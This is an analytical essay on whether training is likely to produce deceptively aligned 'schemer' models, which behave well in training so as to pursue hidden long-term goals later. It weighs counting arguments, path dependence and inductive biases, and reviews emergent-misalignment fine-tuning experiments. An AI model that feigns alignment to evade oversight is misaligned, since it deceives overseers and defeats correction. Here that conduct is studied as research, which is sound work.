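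That remedy works only if the designers can think of a situation in which the two policies would act differently. It may fail against a model that pursues a goal its designers didn't intend and behaves well in training to help it reach that goal later. Evan Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), and Joe Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In training, a schemer gives the same answers as a model that shares its designers' aims, so both have the same loss. If training produces one more often than the other, an implicit bias must be the reason.

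### Small steps towards a schemer

Hubinger considers three kinds of model that would all do perfectly in training, even on situations designed to catch them out.

| Kind of model | Why it behaves well in training | What training has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the designers' goal | An exact copy of that goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | It aims to do whatever the designers want | A reliable way to pick out their wishes from what it knows about the world |
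| Deceptively aligned | It has some other long-term goal, which good behaviour now will serve | Any long-term goal |

He asks which of them training would produce under each of two assumptions. Under high path dependence, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each run happens to learn early. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on the same simple solution.

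Hubinger's argument for the case of high path dependence begins with a model that has learned rough proxies for its task, such as "go right". Correcting a proxy brings smaller gains as the remaining mistakes get rarer. Meanwhile the model learns more about the world, including that it is being trained and what its designers want, so it knows more about the task than its behaviour reflects. Gradient descent could use this knowledge by perfecting every proxy or by building a reliable pointer to the designers' wishes, but Hubinger thinks both would take many steps, while turning an existing proxy into a long-term goal would take few. A model that wanted as many gold coins as possible, for ever, could work out that it should do as it is told until training ends.

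This argument assumes that a short series of small weight changes leads from the proxy to the long-term goal, and that each change improves the reward. Nobody has shown whether scheming is like a staircase function, where every step helps, or like a parity, where the early steps don't. A model that cares slightly about the distant future might not behave any better in training than one that doesn't care at all. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection but doesn't think it rules out the transition. People have also had strong but mistaken intuitions that eyes could not evolve by small steps.

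The argument also assumes that gradient descent can change a model's goal while leaving the rest of the model intact. Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that a model's aims will instead be a tangle of habits and rules of thumb, which would be harder to redirect. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained to reproduce an image of a skull gives this doubt a little support because its internal representation was fractured, though it was tiny and had no goals.

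Carlsmith describes another route to scheming, which does not require gradient descent to push the model towards it. A model might acquire a long-term goal by accident, because pursuing it happened to go along with high reward. Once the model understood that it was in training, the goal would give it a reason to behave well. The CoinRun experiments show that agents do learn accidental proxies, but not that the proxies extend beyond the current task. Training also penalises a long-term goal whenever the model gives up reward now to pursue it. Designers could also search for such goals before the model knows enough to hide them, if they can tell when that is.

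According to Hubinger, a schemer's goal would then stop changing, because any long-term goal would produce the same good behaviour, so the loss would no longer affect the goal. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the objection that a goal that doesn't affect the loss isn't held in place either. It could drift as training continues, much as an RNA sequence drifts along its neutral network without changing shape. Behaving well would then be a poor way for the model to protect its goal, which weakens its reason to scheme.

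### Does the path matter at all?

Hubinger cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes performed very differently on new kinds of example, and training by trial and error can succeed or fail depending only on the random seed. As evidence for low path dependence, he notes that networks trained on arithmetic sometimes give poor answers to new problems for a long time and then settle on an exact method, whatever happened earlier. He also cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling, and he leans slightly towards low path dependence.

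Carlsmith points out that "path dependence" combines several questions, including whether a different random start changes the result and whether the order in which training builds a model's parts puts some models out of reach. The BERT results concern only the random start. Drawing networks at random until one fitted the data would also give a different network each time, though it follows no path. Conversely, networks could all converge on one arithmetic method because it is the only one training can build in small steps.

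Developmental constraints matter here only if the order in which training builds a model affects the result. Carlsmith compares SGD to evolution, which has apparently had difficulty producing wheels, perhaps because it has to build organisms gradually (though wheels might also be useless in most habitats). If SGD behaved like random sampling, building a model gradually would make no difference to the outcome. Some researchers expect something close to this, because a network has so many weights that there should nearly always be some downhill route to a better solution. But evolution also has a huge number of directions available, as Carlsmith notes, and this hasn't made every form reachable. The later comparisons found a gap between SGD and random sampling on small image tasks, which also weakens the case for ignoring the path. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and thinks scheming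 is more likely if it does.

### Counting schemers

If the path doesn't matter, the outcome depends on which kind of model training favours among those that fit the data. In Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples. High-reward schemers therefore outnumber other high-reward models, so SGD will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, whose premise is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer. The possibility therefore deserves to be taken seriously unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it.

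The missing premise is easier to see in symbols. Let $N_s$ be the number of scheming policies with high reward and $p_s$ the average probability that training ends at any one of them. Let $N_o$ and $p_o$ be the same quantities for all other policies with high reward. Then

$$P(\text{schemer}) = \frac{N_s\,p_s}{N_s\,p_s + N_o\,p_o}$$

The strict argument compares $N_s$ with $N_o$, so it works only if $p_s$ is not much smaller than $p_o$. If there are 1,000 schemers for each non-schemer, but training is 10,000 times less likely to reach any particular schemer than any particular non-schemer, the probability of a schemer is 1 in 11. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a man choosing where to eat. If his town has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one, we still can't infer much about where he will go, because he might prefer Mexican food.

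In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope show how badly a count can mislead. They use a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The examples fix 992 answers and leave the others open, so the number of functions that fit them is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

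Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every new problem, yet networks trained this way do generalise. From a counting argument, we would expect them to memorise their examples and learn nothing about addition. Networks generalise even though they can represent the bad functions too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained a classifier with an added reward for mistakes on held-out examples. It got nearly all its training examples right but was less than 53 per cent accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The same kind of network reached 98.5 per cent with ordinary training.

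Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided up. If the outcomes are a die's six faces, each gets a probability of one sixth, but if they are all the angles at which a die could come to rest, the principle predicts that dice will often balance on a corner.

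In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others replied that the argument should count weight settings, not functions. Because of simplicity bias, counting weight settings predicts that networks will generalise, and supporters of this approach think it still favours schemers. This is a better argument, but it still needs a measure, and nobody has estimated how much of a large model's weight space belongs to schemers. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general form of these arguments, which requires that there be no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. The dispute is about whether that condition holds.

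A network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, so testing exposes it. A schemer would do well on new examples that resemble its training data and would behave differently only when it had a real opportunity to scheme. Evidence that networks generalise rather than memorise therefore defeats the strict argument, but it does not show that training avoids schemers.

Carlsmith tries to estimate the relevant biases instead of counting. A schemer can have a simpler goal, but it has to do extra reasoning to work out why it should behave well. Suppose a model uses 1 per cent of its weights to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the weights, which is roughly the most a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If the extra reasoning takes 10 steps out of 10,000, it uses a thousandth of the model's computation.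 That is a thousand times the fraction of the weights saved, so he guesses that a direct comparison favours models that don't scheme. He calls this a toy calculation, and it assumes that equal fractions of the weights and the computation matter about equally to training. Hubinger reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks training favours simplicity much more strongly than speed. He points to language models trained for translation, where the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new text.

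Belrose and Pope add that spectral bias makes schemers less likely, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But spectral bias mostly affects how early a network learns something. Language models also learn many sharp distinctions when training rewards doing so, such as how the word "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

These disagreements lead to very different conclusions. Hubinger thinks deception is the default outcome. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, given standard methods and a goal-directed model capable of it. Belrose and Pope's estimate is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. These estimates do not all concern exactly the same event, but their wide range suggests that existing evidence does little to establish how easily training reaches a schemer.

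### Broad and narrow harm

Researchers can study the same kind of question in language models with a simpler pair of solutions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. The effect nearly disappeared when the user in the training examples requested the same flawed code for a security class. Betley and his colleagues called the result emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with other datasets, including one of bad medical advice. Their paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reports that experts surveyed before the original result was published had not expected anything like it.

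A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers in general. Both solutions fit the training examples, which are all medical. Soligo, Turner and others compared the two. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's group found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability.

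Efficiency here means the loss that a solution achieves for a given size of change to the weights. To compare the two solutions, one can scale their weight changes to the same length, or norm, and measure the loss of each on the medical examples. A made-up model with two weights shows why training might favor the general solution. Suppose that the harmfulness of an answer is $u + 0.5v$ on medical questions and $u$ on all others, and that training starts from $u = v = 0$ and aims for 1 on medical questions. The purely narrow solution is $u = 0$, $v = 2$, a change of length 2. The fully general one is $u = 1$, $v = 0$, a change of length 1. Scaled down to length 1, the narrow change produces a harmfulness of only 0.5 on medical questions, while the general one produces 1. Gradient descent moves along the direction $(1, 0.5)$ and stops at $u = 0.8$, $v = 0.4$, so the model also becomes 0.8 harmful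 on questions it never saw in training. Training relies more on $u$, the weight shared by all questions, because it affects the output on medical questions more than $v$ does.

A solution is more stable the more its weights can be disturbed while its loss stays low. A more stable solution takes up more room in weight space, so a noisy or random search is more likely to land on it and stay there. Efficiency and stability are therefore evidence about which solutions training is likely to reach, and the arguments about schemers lack this kind of evidence.

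Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different path would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell steadily, restarted, or cycled up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and less broad misalignment than the other. The differences they found were small, and shrank when they tested the models on more questions. This is weak evidence that the path makes little difference, because the runs all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in learning rate.

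Some of the harm may come from further training of any kind partly undoing a model's earlier safety training, rather than from the model learning to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most popular answers, but both caused some.

### How broad is the broad solution?

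In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that the harm was greater on questions closer to the fine-tuning data. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each was from its average representation of the fine-tuning examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another AI model rate how "evil" its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and rating averaged $-0.73$, compared with about $-0.07$ without fine-tuning. They averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the internal layer that gave the best result, so single answers would probably be harder to predict.

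The format of the examples mattered as well. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code with the same content, and the insecure code as advice. Misalignment was 52.5 per cent lower on average when the examples were written as code. They also tested an earlier claim that different harmful datasets push a model's internal state in nearly the same direction. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (identical directions would give 1), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of $-0.04$. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

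*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

These results are consistent with the comparison of broad and narrow solutions, but they change what "broad" means. Models seem to generalise more from harmful examples to questions that look similar to them, including many on other subjects, than to other questions. In the two-weight model, this would mean that $u$ is a feature of requests for advice but not of requests for code. The solution that training reaches then depends on what the pretrained model already represents as similar.

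### From fine-tuning to full training

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a great deal of harmful text, so a small change can draw on behaviour the model has already learned. A network with random weights has no such behaviour to draw on, and a broad harmful solution might be no easier for it to learn than a narrow one. Most of these experiments also changed the model only through LoRA. Full training moves the weights much further, and the distance from the starting weights may then matter less.

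A model in full training is also unlikely to receive only harmful examples on a single subject. Its examples cover many subjects, and many show the behaviour its designers want. These examples distinguish a narrowly harmful model from a broadly harmful one, but they don't distinguish a well-behaved model from a schemer, because a schemer behaves perfectly on them. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the fine-tuned model is openly harmful on its training examples.

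A general preference for broad solutions could therefore be reassuring. If "behave well" is easier to learn than "behave well while in training", then good behaviour should spread to new situations as easily as bad behaviour does. But Hubinger's schemer doesn't have to learn separate rules for training and for later. It has one goal throughout, and it behaves well in training because of that goal and its knowledge of its situation. The comparison therefore depends on whether an already capable model would change less by adopting its designers' aims or by extending one of its own proxy goals into the future. Researchers could compare an aligned model and a schemer for stability and for loss at equal weight norm, but they would first have to build a schemer that does just as well in training.
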